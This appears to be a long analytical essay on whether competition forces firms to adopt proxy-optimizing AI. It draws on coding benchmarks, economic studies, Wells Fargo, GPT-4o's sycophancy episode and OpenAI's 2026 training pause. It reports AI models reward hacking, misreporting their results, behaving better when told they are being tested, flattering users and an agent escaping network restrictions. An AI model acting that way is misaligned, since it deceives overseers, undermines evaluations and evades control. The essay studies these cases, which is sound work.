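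The newest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Cognition finds that models follow long, careful specifications very well but struggle to infer what a user wants and to respect unstated constraints.

Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% also reflects criteria that would not block acceptance, so it isn't the share of its patches that maintainers would accept. The standard may also be higher than the one the projects apply to people. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project adopted. A low score also doesn't prove that measurability is the problem, because some tasks are simply hard. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 but only 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where software does the grading.

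### Whether the gap is growing

Christiano predicted that the gap would widen, which cannot be tested with a single set of scores. METR estimated that, across models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

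The reasons for rejection suggest that code quality lags behind test performance, more than that the two have permanently separated. The models seem to have learned first to make programs work and then to write them well. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, acceptance hardly improved, but many patches that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality.

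Comparing SWE-2 with Kimi K3 is a second way to look at the trend. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, so the differences between their scores show what the extra training improved.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |

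The fairest comparison is between Terminal-Bench 4 and FrontierCode 2.0, where Kimi K3 started from similar scores. Training with a reward of success minus cost helped about as much on the maintainers' criteria as on the automatic tests. Skill at one may carry over to the other, or Cognition, which created both SWE-2 and FrontierCode, may have already built some of the maintainers' concerns into its checks for success. Either explanation counts against a widening gap, at least in this case.

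Scores on the maintainers' standard have also risen quickly. The top score on the main set of FrontierCode tasks rose from 34.3% in June 2026 to 54.6% by October, although Cognition revised the benchmark in between. In software, the gap existed for models up to late 2025, and later evidence suggests it is stable or closing.

Money explains part of this. The original FrontierCode has 150 tasks, so at 40 hours each the maintainers put in at least 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. Once they have written the criteria, software can apply them to any number of patches at little cost, and a developer could train on criteria of this kind. METR raised this possibility in 2025. If language models can judge messy or subjective tasks, the shortage of checkable answers is less likely to hold AI back for long.

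This progress narrows the gap between training feedback and deployment feedback, but it does not extend to the goals that worried Christiano most. A maintainer can read a patch and decide the same day whether to accept it, but nobody can tell from reading a school curriculum what kind of lives its pupils will lead. The recent results support both Christiano's view in the 2021 exchange that developers would find ways to train for what reviewers want and Ngo's expectation that more general systems would cope better with vague instructions.

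### Systems that exploit the score

Training against a judge works only as long as a high score is hard to get without doing the job. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent it by having each task's author write deliberately wrong solutions that might still pass, and by asking Cognition's own coding agent to look for further loopholes. In METR's 2025 study, the AI agent found the human developers' solution online in several runs, and METR had to exclude those runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run on FrontierCode 1.1 gets zero if the agent unfairly consults a source that contains the solution.

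Recent models exploit scores less often in environments built to tempt them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported results from an unfinished benchmark of such environments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In most of the environments, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated. If developers had trained this behaviour away in general, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's fear that systems learn to seek the rater's approval.

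A further test made the improvement look less secure. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the instructions identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The newer model therefore cheated less even without the line, but much of its good conduct in this environment depended on being told about the test.

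Some of the cheating was also hard to spot. peralice first assumed that the automatic grader had made mistakes, because Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded honest, but then found that the model had reported numbers different enough from those in its code to matter. On an ordinary Terminal-Bench 4 task with a raised target, it moved work outside the part of the program that the grader was timing. peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, but stressed that the results came from a couple of days' work.

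Ngo argues that a system would have had no practice at fooling the people who evaluate it for deployment, but a model may not need practice with a particular evaluation if it can recognize evaluations in general. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures from safety audits of Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards). Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal states during the audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A company deciding whether to deploy the model therefore cannot correct the audit results for that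 effect.

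## Whether the best score decides who wins

Rivals' better scores on a proxy hurt an organization that refuses to optimize it only if those scores decide who gets the customers, the money or the votes. This second premise is the weakest part of Christiano's argument, because the proxy has to meet two conditions that are hard to meet together. It must differ from what people want, since otherwise pursuing it would do no damage. It must also stay closely tied to whatever keeps an organization in business or in power, since otherwise adopters would gain nothing by raising it, and many bad proxies lack that tie.

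| | A high score gives people what they want | A high score does not give people what they want |
|---|---|---|
| A high score helps the organization win | Clicks on a search engine's results | Hours spent watching YouTube |
| A high score does not help it win | Lasting cures at a clinic that charges per visit | Accounts opened at Wells Fargo |

Only the YouTube case fits Christiano's story. Google used viewing hours as a proxy for how happy people were with the videos, according to *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019). Someone may regret watching for three hours, but those hours still bring in more advertising money than one hour would.

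The argument fails in the other cells. Ngo pointed out in his 2021 exchange with Christiano that Google mainly optimizes its search engine for easily measured results, and that people still find information far more easily than before. A company that refused to compete on those results might well lose, but to a rival that served people better. The clinic loses income by doing good, so competition gives it no reason to pursue lasting cures. At Wells Fargo, a large US bank, pursuing new accounts ended up hurting the bank as well as its customers, so a competitor that refused to do the same would mostly just have to wait.

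A proxy can stop tracking what customers want while still tracking the company's success, as profit does in Christiano's story when corporations turn from serving customers to manipulating them. A narrower target, such as sales or viewing hours, may stop tracking both at the same time.

### Metrics against reality

Ngo argued that chasing metrics wins only where an organization's success depends on people who watch metrics, not on reality. A company that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. A company that does everything to keep customers this month loses them over the years. A company whose staff hold beliefs that are correct in easily measured ways will lose to one whose staff think in useful ways. He worried more about organizations that depend on politicians, who may look only at the numbers.

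Ngo also thought that innovation and exploration drive the economy more than optimizing metrics does, and that innovation is hard to measure. In a long technological stagnation, companies might have to make everything they do as efficient as possible, and they would have plenty of old data to use for trial and error. Rapid progress in AI would instead open up new kinds of growth and make old data obsolete. He could imagine a race to the bottom over how addictive newsfeeds are, but he doubted that most companies depend on anything similar. So he accepted that some proxies belong in the YouTube cell but disputed how much of the economy they cover.

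Christiano replied that earning money, gaining users and surviving for a long time are easily measured goals too. Firms pursue these goals through shorter-term proxies. A manager can't wait ten years to find out whether the company will survive, but can look at this quarter's profit, and can use this week's sales to estimate that profit. He expected competition to push AI in the same direction. Maximizing wealth over 100 minutes is almost useless outside fields like day trading, where market prices show at once whether a position has gained. People will therefore want AI that works over longer periods, and useful long tasks include preparing for the future and acquiring flexible influence.

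He added that measurable goals help mainly by making an organization more coherent and stable. Non-profits with a bottom-line number seemed to him better at pursuing that number than at pursuing things they couldn't measure. For example, a charity that counts the wells it digs can compare two branches and tell a new director what to continue, while one that wants villagers to flourish may spend years arguing about what that means. Christiano gave no data for this, though it matches ordinary experience of organizations. AI that understood vague aims could give the second charity some of the same coherence, but only if the AI was intent-aligned.

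This is a good answer to Ngo's examples. The company that beats a rival recklessly pursuing revenue is still pursuing money, over a longer period, and a company that refuses proxy-optimizing AI gains nothing when a rival replaces a bad proxy with a better one. But no company can learn how to survive for ten years by quick trial and error. It has to rely on short-term proxies for survival, and pushing hard enough on one of them can make it stop predicting survival.

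Christiano had already conceded part of this in his 2019 strategy-stealing essay. He wrote that where organizations care only about short-term metrics, the problem "can fix itself over the very long run", presumably because organizations that look further ahead outlast the others. He worried instead about a society that optimizes "generalizations of short-term metrics". For instance, an AI system trained to raise quarterly profit might come to pursue wealth over decades. Competition would then remove the short-sighted adopters and leave the far-sighted ones, who are a greater danger to a refuser. He did not say how long the very long run is, and if AI transforms the economy within a few years, the correction may come too late.

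The same passage gives a reason to worry less about present-day organizations, because Christiano thought institutions were considerably weaker than people at pursuing their own goals. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one of them, but most of its influence goes into wages and dividends. It does antisocial things largely because influential people want it to make money. If a metric stops making them money and they find out, they have the motive and the power to drop it.

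### A bonus that ruins the product

A proxy can stop tracking success in an ordinary firm, even without fraud or AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They began with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder, but opponents expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

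In the model, the worker has a limited amount of attention, so effort on one task makes effort on the others more costly. People also do some work willingly without a bonus, and they will divide that work however the employer prefers. A bonus for the measured task gets more effort out of them but draws it away from everything else. If neither side minds risk and both tasks are worth doing, the best bonus is

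b = Vm − dVu

where Vm is the value of one more hour of measured work, Vu is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each measured hour displaces. Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth $30 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth $50 an hour. The best bonus is then 30 − 25, or $5. If it displaces 48 minutes instead, the result is −$10, and the employer would gain by discouraging the measured work. Where workers can lower their own scores at no cost to themselves, the employer may do best to pay no bonus at all.

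The result is stronger when the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put all their effort into that. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

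In a simple example, a worker has ten hours to divide between measured work, m, and unmeasured work, u, and the real output is m × u. One firm pays for m, so its worker spends all ten hours on it and produces 10 × 0 = 0. Another firm pays a flat wage and asks for an even split. Its score on m is half the first firm's, but its worker produces 5 × 5 = 25, the most possible in ten hours.

Real companies often limit rewards for measured output or add other checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates were fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often checked quality carefully. Burger King and McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this is because franchisees own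 the long-term value of their restaurants and so have a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. These patterns have other possible explanations, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always forces a firm to reward the best score.

The flat wage works because people do some unrewarded work when asked. A hospital that refuses AI still employs such people. A hospital that delegates to a system trained only on scored results may be stuck with m = 10, unless the system is intent-aligned, and Christiano's story assumes that it isn't. In that respect, the hospital that refuses has the advantage in the model. It also doesn't have to refuse AI for every task if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so the hospital could use AI for the easily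 measured ones.

### How soon buyers notice

The firm with the worthless product can still win for a while. Suppose the two firms compete for $15 million of sales a year, and buyers can see m immediately but discover the real output only later. At first, buyers divide their spending in proportion to m, so the firm that pays for m gets $10 million and the flat-wage firm gets $5 million. Once buyers discover the real output, the flat-wage firm gets all $15 million.

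| Buyers notice after | Ten-year sales of the firm that pays for m | Ten-year sales of the flat-wage firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $20 million | $130 million |
| 5 years | $50 million | $100 million |
| 7.5 years | $75 million | $75 million |
| More than 10 years | $100 million | $50 million |

The flat-wage firm also has to stay open until buyers notice. If it costs $7 million a year to run, it loses $2 million a year until then, so $6 million in reserves would last three years. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much financial slack real firms have.

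The table assumes that the first firm can't stop chasing the score. Suppose instead that it switches to a flat wage on the day buyers notice, and that buyers don't hold the past against it, so the two firms split the market equally from then on. If buyers notice after two years, the first firm sells $80 million over the decade and the firm that refused to chase the score sells $70 million. On these assumptions, the first firm sells more however quickly buyers notice. The refuser does better only if buyers remember what the first firm did, or if somebody penalizes that firm.

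### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Pursuing a proxy did eventually hurt Wells Fargo, though it took a long time. From 1998, the bank focused increasingly on selling additional products to existing customers. It reported its progress to investors using a "cross-sell metric", the average number of products per household. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later brought a case against Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the bank's retail division. The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) reports that the metric rose from 5.2 in early 2009 to 6.17 in 2014, with a long-term goal of 8. The bank called it a leading indicator of revenue and earnings, which is the sort of link between short-term and long-term goals that Christiano had in mind.

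Staff under pressure to meet the targets raised the number without selling anything customers wanted. In the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank admits that employees forged signatures, opened accounts without permission and moved customers' money into them. The bank estimated that customers may not have authorized about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. According to the SEC, unused debit cards could count toward the metric for up to four years. The bank also based each year's sales goals on the previous year's sales, including fake ones, so the cheating made the next year's targets harder to reach honestly.

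The division's top managers knew about the cheating as early as 2002, and an internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004. The bank fired more than 5,300 people for it between 2011 and 2016 but left the sales model largely alone. The SEC, which later settled with Tolstedt for a $3 million penalty, alleged that she resisted changing how the bank measured sales because a change might lower the metric. Employees also altered customers' contact details so that the bank could not reach them for satisfaction surveys, which might have shown that the sales figures were misleading.

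The press broke the pattern in late 2013, when the Los Angeles Times published two articles, the second based partly on interviews with 28 former and seven current employees. Sales dropped immediately, and the metric stopped rising at 6.17, then fell to 6.15. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million, and the bank's market value fell by billions as investors learned how widespread the misconduct was. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion, including $500 million for investors it had misled with the inflated metric, according to the SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020).

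The penalty most relevant to a theory about competition was a limit on growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years*, 2026). It lifted the limit in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the action in March 2026, after nearly a decade of repairs at the bank (Federal Reserve, 2026). If a rival of equal size had grown by 5% a year while the limit applied, Wells Fargo would have ended up about 30% smaller than that rival. Christiano predicts this kind of loss of share for those who refuse proxy-optimizing AI, but here it fell on a company that had pursued a proxy.

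Still, the case supports Ngo less than it first seems to. The managers first knew of the misconduct more than a decade before newspapers reported it, and in that time a bank with honest targets would have looked worse to any investor comparing cross-sell figures. Investors can focus on metrics as much as politicians can. At a conference in 2014, an analyst pressed Tolstedt about why the cross-sell figure was growing at its slowest pace in decades. Public agencies also imposed the heaviest known penalties, so a bank that had captured its regulators, as corporations do in Christiano's story, might have escaped most of the penalties.

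The exposure also depended on people who had seen the cheating from inside. AI systems doing the same work would have no former colleagues for a reporter to call. But unlike employees forging signatures in a branch office, they might leave complete records, and an investigator with access to those records could find the pattern in days. Whether the records would make up for the missing witnesses would depend on who can read them and whether those people have a reason to look.

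### Failures that nobody sees

Some proxies fail so obviously that nobody needs to investigate. George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex method, an efficient way to find the best solution to a problem with many numerical constraints, used an early IBM computer to plan his diet. He told his wife to serve whatever was in the plan. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar, or several litres in another version of the story. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he went back to a common-sense diet.

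Grue_Slinky, who questioned Christiano's focus on measurability, told this story to argue that people try a new method on everything, soon notice where it fails, and stop using it there. Dantzig lost nothing by dropping the computed diet. He could see that it was absurd before he drank any of the vinegar it prescribed, and no colleague was gaining an advantage over him by following such a diet.

One commenter replied that the early programs only made recommendations, which people could ignore. A modern AI system may act before anyone has looked at its plan, and its mistakes are harder to spot. The commenter also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who believed that social media systems trained to maximize clicks change their users' views to make the users more predictable. The commenter noted that Yann LeCun of Facebook had said the company changed this some time ago. If Russell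 was right, asking users whether they are satisfied would be a poor check, because the system has changed what satisfies them, which Dantzig's program could not do.

If buyers never notice a failure, the firm that pays for m keeps twice its rival's sales indefinitely, and premise 2 holds in full, unless the failure hurts the firm itself. That can happen even if nobody knows the cause. If a factory's AI neglects maintenance because no score depends on it, the machines break down and the factory loses money. The advantage lasts only if the damage falls on others, such as customers who can't judge what they bought or people who never dealt with the firm. The misled shareholders in Christiano's story fit this condition, since they may never see evidence that their money did no good, and their advisers keep collecting fees.

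Ngo doubted that catastrophic failures could stay hidden. In a highly automated economy, people could track far more quantities than they can today and analyse them with machine learning, so they would have to be very confused to miss a disaster. More data would have helped at Wells Fargo, where anyone who compared the number of accounts with the number in use could have seen the problem. It would help much less with a school or a charity, where people disagree about what a good result looks like and may wait decades for it. Premise 2 is much more plausible for such services than for aircraft or bridges, whose failures are hard to hide from their users.

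## Firms and workers that keep human judgment

A rival with better scores can take some of a refuser's customers without putting the refuser out of business. The damage depends on premise 3, that competition is strong enough to shrink or remove those who fall behind. Economists have studied a more general version of this question for decades, namely how long a business can keep a habit that costs it money.

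### The price of a preference

The economist Armen Alchian explained in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) why markets might remove costly habits even if nobody understands them. Managers can't see far enough ahead to maximize profit, he argued, but only firms that make a profit survive. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road. Likewise, a firm's reasons for keeping human judgment would not matter if the habit made it run out of money.

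To pass Alchian's test, a firm only has to make some profit, not the most possible, and it can do so by luck. A firm that refuses proxy-optimizing AI is in danger only if firms that adopt it push prices below the refusing firm's costs.

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) models employers who give up profit to indulge a prejudice. A prejudiced employer acts as if a Black worker whose wage is w cost w(1 + d), where d measures the strength of the prejudice. The employer turns down good Black workers, hires white workers at a higher wage and earns less. An owner who dislikes handing decisions to AI behaves similarly, with d measuring the strength of that dislike. If AI settles an insurance claim at a cost of a, the owner keeps human staff as long as they settle it for less than a(1 + d).

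Suppose settling a claim costs $90 with AI and $100 with people, including an ordinary return on capital. An owner with a d of 0.15 treats the AI as if it cost $103.50 and keeps the staff. As long as most firms do the same, the price stays near $100 and the owner earns roughly an ordinary return. But adopters earn an extra $10 on every claim, so they expand and new ones enter the market until the price falls to $90. The owner then loses $10 a claim, or $100,000 a year on 10,000 claims. A rich owner can cover that loss indefinitely, but a company with outside shareholders probably can't.

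Becker's theory also shows how a firm that keeps human judgment can survive. If enough customers will pay $10 more to have a person settle their claim, the price of human service stays at $100 and competition preserves that service, just as it can preserve discrimination when customers are prejudiced. Unlike prejudice, human judgment can also be useful to the firm, since a careful claims handler may catch expensive mistakes, which narrows the $10 gap.

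### How much inefficiency markets tolerate

Ngo doubted that real competition is this harsh. He thought firms already have slack, and he expected AI to make society so rich that people would overlook massive inefficiencies in many places. Studies of ordinary industries support his claim about slack, at least for the economy before AI.

In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson reports that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. These gaps tend to persist from one year to the next, so they don't just reflect some plants having a bad year. A firm that refuses proxy-optimizing AI and has costs 10% above its rivals' would be at a much smaller disadvantage than the 10th-percentile plant,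 which is still in business.

Slack varies between markets, though. In an earlier study of ready-mixed concrete, which spoils too quickly to travel far, Syverson found smaller productivity gaps in local markets with many plants close together. Builders there could easily switch to a better supplier, so the worst plants did not last. By the same logic, the only hospital in a remote town can afford an expensive practice that an online shop can't.

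Markets select for strong demand more than for efficiency. Most productivity studies measure output by its sales value, so a plant that charges more can look like one that makes more. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) by studying 11 products simple enough to count, including white bread, block ice and concrete. They used US census records of prices and quantities from 1977 to 1997, with nearly 18,000 plant observations. Physically efficient plants were more likely to survive, but differences in demand mattered more, so a plant with loyal customers could outlast a more efficient one.

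A market that selects by profit helps a refuser whose customers value human judgment. But it also rewards a firm that uses AI to manipulate its customers into buying more, as corporations do in Christiano's story, even if the firm's product is no better and no cheaper to make.

An experiment in India shows that firms can survive without adopting profitable practices. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied 28 plants in 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants gave 14 plants a free month of diagnosis and four months of help with routine practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Six control plants received only the diagnosis. Productivity in the plants that received help rose by 17% within a year, and the researchers estimated that annual profit rose by about $300,000 per plant. The practices were standard elsewhere, yet competition had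 not forced these firms to adopt them or close.

This was partly because better-run firms could not easily expand. Owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family to run a plant, so a firm's size depended on how many male relatives were available to manage it. AI might remove this limit, because a firm that trusts its AI can use the same system at a hundred sites. In industries where managers' time is the main limit on growth, AI could therefore strengthen competition, which Christiano does not assume in his argument.

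The recent trend in the United States goes the other way. Ryan Decker and colleagues, in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), found that employment at businesses had become less responsive to their productivity over recent decades, so productive firms grew less relative to unproductive ones than they once would have.

### Firms that paid for a prejudice

Becker's prediction about prejudice gives a more direct test of whether a costly preference puts firms out of business. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014), Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner followed Austrian start-ups using records that link employers to their workers. They treated a share of women far below the industry average as a sign of prejudice. Firms that started with very few women closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, while a higher share made no difference to survival.

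Some of these firms may have had few women for reasons other than prejudice, such as working in a technical speciality that was also risky. But firms that began with very few women and stayed open tended to hire more of them over time. If firms that refuse AI behave the same way, some will survive by adopting it, and counting bankruptcies will understate the pressure on them. For someone who wants human judgment to keep its place in the economy, a firm that gives in is as much a loss as one that closes.

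American evidence suggests weaker pressure on established businesses. In *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (2002), Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske found that among US plants with a lot of market power, those that employed more women were more profitable. The others were apparently giving up profit by discriminating against women, yet over five years there was little sign that they grew more slowly or that less prejudiced owners bought them out. Start-ups have few reserves and little market power, which may explain why the Austrian firms suffered more.

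### Switching off the feed

Social media companies can measure precisely what they lose by declining an optimizer, because they can switch it off for some users and leave it on for others. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta did this for three months with consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. One group kept the usual feed, which an algorithm ranks by predicted interest, and another saw the newest posts first. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), with about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

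They compared the time participants spent each day with that of the average US user, whose time counts as 1 in this table.

| | Ranked feed | Newest posts first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.73 | 1.37 | −21% |
| Instagram | 2.07 | 1.84 | −11% |

A company that sells advertising would notice a fall of 21%. Instagram users whose phones the researchers tracked spent some of the lost time on competitors, TikTok and YouTube, as premise 3 predicts. But the experiment changed the feed only for individuals. If a whole platform dropped its ranking, the people who post on it would change their behaviour too, so the loss could be larger or smaller.

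Users' political knowledge and hostility to the other party hardly changed with the simpler feed, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so they did not clearly gain from it. Removing an optimizer does not automatically put human judgment in its place, since nobody was choosing what these users should see.

Facebook had accepted a smaller loss of this kind in 2018. In January, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over videos and news, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. The share price fell by more than 4% the next day. Later that month, the company said that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. Its revenue for 2018 still rose by 37%, to $55.8 billion. Nobody knows what it would have earned without the change, but investors' initial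 fears did not predict that year's sales well.

The change was also less of a refusal than it appeared, because Facebook replaced time spent with a score that heavily weighted comments and shares. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 that the company's own researchers had found the new score rewarded outrage. Facebook gave up some of one proxy and pursued another, so its experience shows only that a dominant company can survive a dip in a metric it cares about.

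### A model that users preferred

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between its metrics and its staff's judgment. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

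The update did well on almost every measure OpenAI used before release. Its results on the standard evaluations, which OpenAI calls a proxy for usefulness, looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. But some expert testers who talked with the model felt it was "slightly off", and none of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' word alone, but decided to go ahead because users had responded well.

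OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote, "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode is good evidence that a capable company can let a proxy override sound human judgment, but much weaker evidence that refusing would have hurt the company. The testers' advice would have left the existing version in place, and users went back to that version within a week anyway. In its account of the decision, OpenAI cites the user test results and does not mention a rival. It also promised that in future cases like this one, it would block the launch over qualitative doubts even when A/B tests look good.

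That commitment soon came under pressure. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had warned staff in October of the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced. He said the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and the company set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is strong evidence that the company feared a safer chatbot would lose users. It is harder to say whether people had left because the chatbot flattered them less, since its rivals were improving at the same time.

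### Eleven days without training

In September 2026, OpenAI paused work that its competitors were free to continue. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an AI agent in a closed test environment had got around network restrictions on September 20 and reached an outside chatbot. An automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Because OpenAI was delaying its own product, the case mainly tests how much a delay harms a firm, rather than what happens when a bank or hospital keeps people in charge of decisions.

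On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people. They wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The quoted phrase includes no figure. OpenAI also had a reason to stress the disadvantage, because doing so supports the case for shared rules that would bind its rivals too.

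OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI also decided to begin a new training run with more alignment measures instead of restarting the one in which the agent had escaped. It therefore probably lost more than the eleven days. Those days alone would set a company back by only about 2%, even if its rivals' capabilities doubled every year.

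OpenAI's revenue shows no damage from the pause, but any lost sales would come later, when customers compare the delayed models with those of competitors. Revenue rose by nearly 50%, to $10 billion, in the July to September quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to newer models and products for businesses. The pause affected only internal research, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running, and it ended a day after the quarter did.

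OpenAI was also short of computing power. It had already stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for its Astra model, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. During a pause, a company in that position can use its idle training chips to serve paying customers, which would offset part of the cost.

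Worse figures came out in the autumn, but they don't measure the pause either. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Landymore links the losses to the company's huge expenses and the revenue discrepancy to a controversy over its projections.

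The safeguards may cost more than the pauses. After an earlier stop in August, many of OpenAI's computing jobs had to wait until the company had moved them to more secure systems, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also estimated the compute cost of its new monitoring at about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unlike a pause, monitoring is a continuing expense, so it could slow a company's growth year after year if rivals don't do the same.

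OpenAI's closest competitor also slowed down. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a situation in which any company that slowed down alone would suffer. When OpenAI held back in August, Anthropic had just argued in a 186-page risk report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But by September 2, Anthropic had paused some of its training too, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, 北京商报 adds. Anthropic was responding to its own security incidents, not rewarding OpenAI's restraint. Still, it faced some of the same disadvantages as OpenAI, and a developer that stopped entirely while its rivals continued might do worse.

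### Whether adopters outgrow everyone else

OpenAI's pause was too short to show whether restraint slows a company's growth. Studies of ordinary firms cover longer periods, but most of their data predate AI agents that can complete a day's work unaided.

The largest lasting difference comes from an older kind of AI. Tania Babina and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), used job advertisements and CVs to measure how many AI specialists US firms employed between 2010 and 2018. Firms whose share of such staff grew by one standard deviation more than others' had about 20% higher sales growth over the eight years, or a little over 2% a year. If that gap lasted for 50 years, firms without AI that began with half the market would end up with about a quarter. The firms that invested may have grown faster anyway, so AI may not have caused the whole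 gap.

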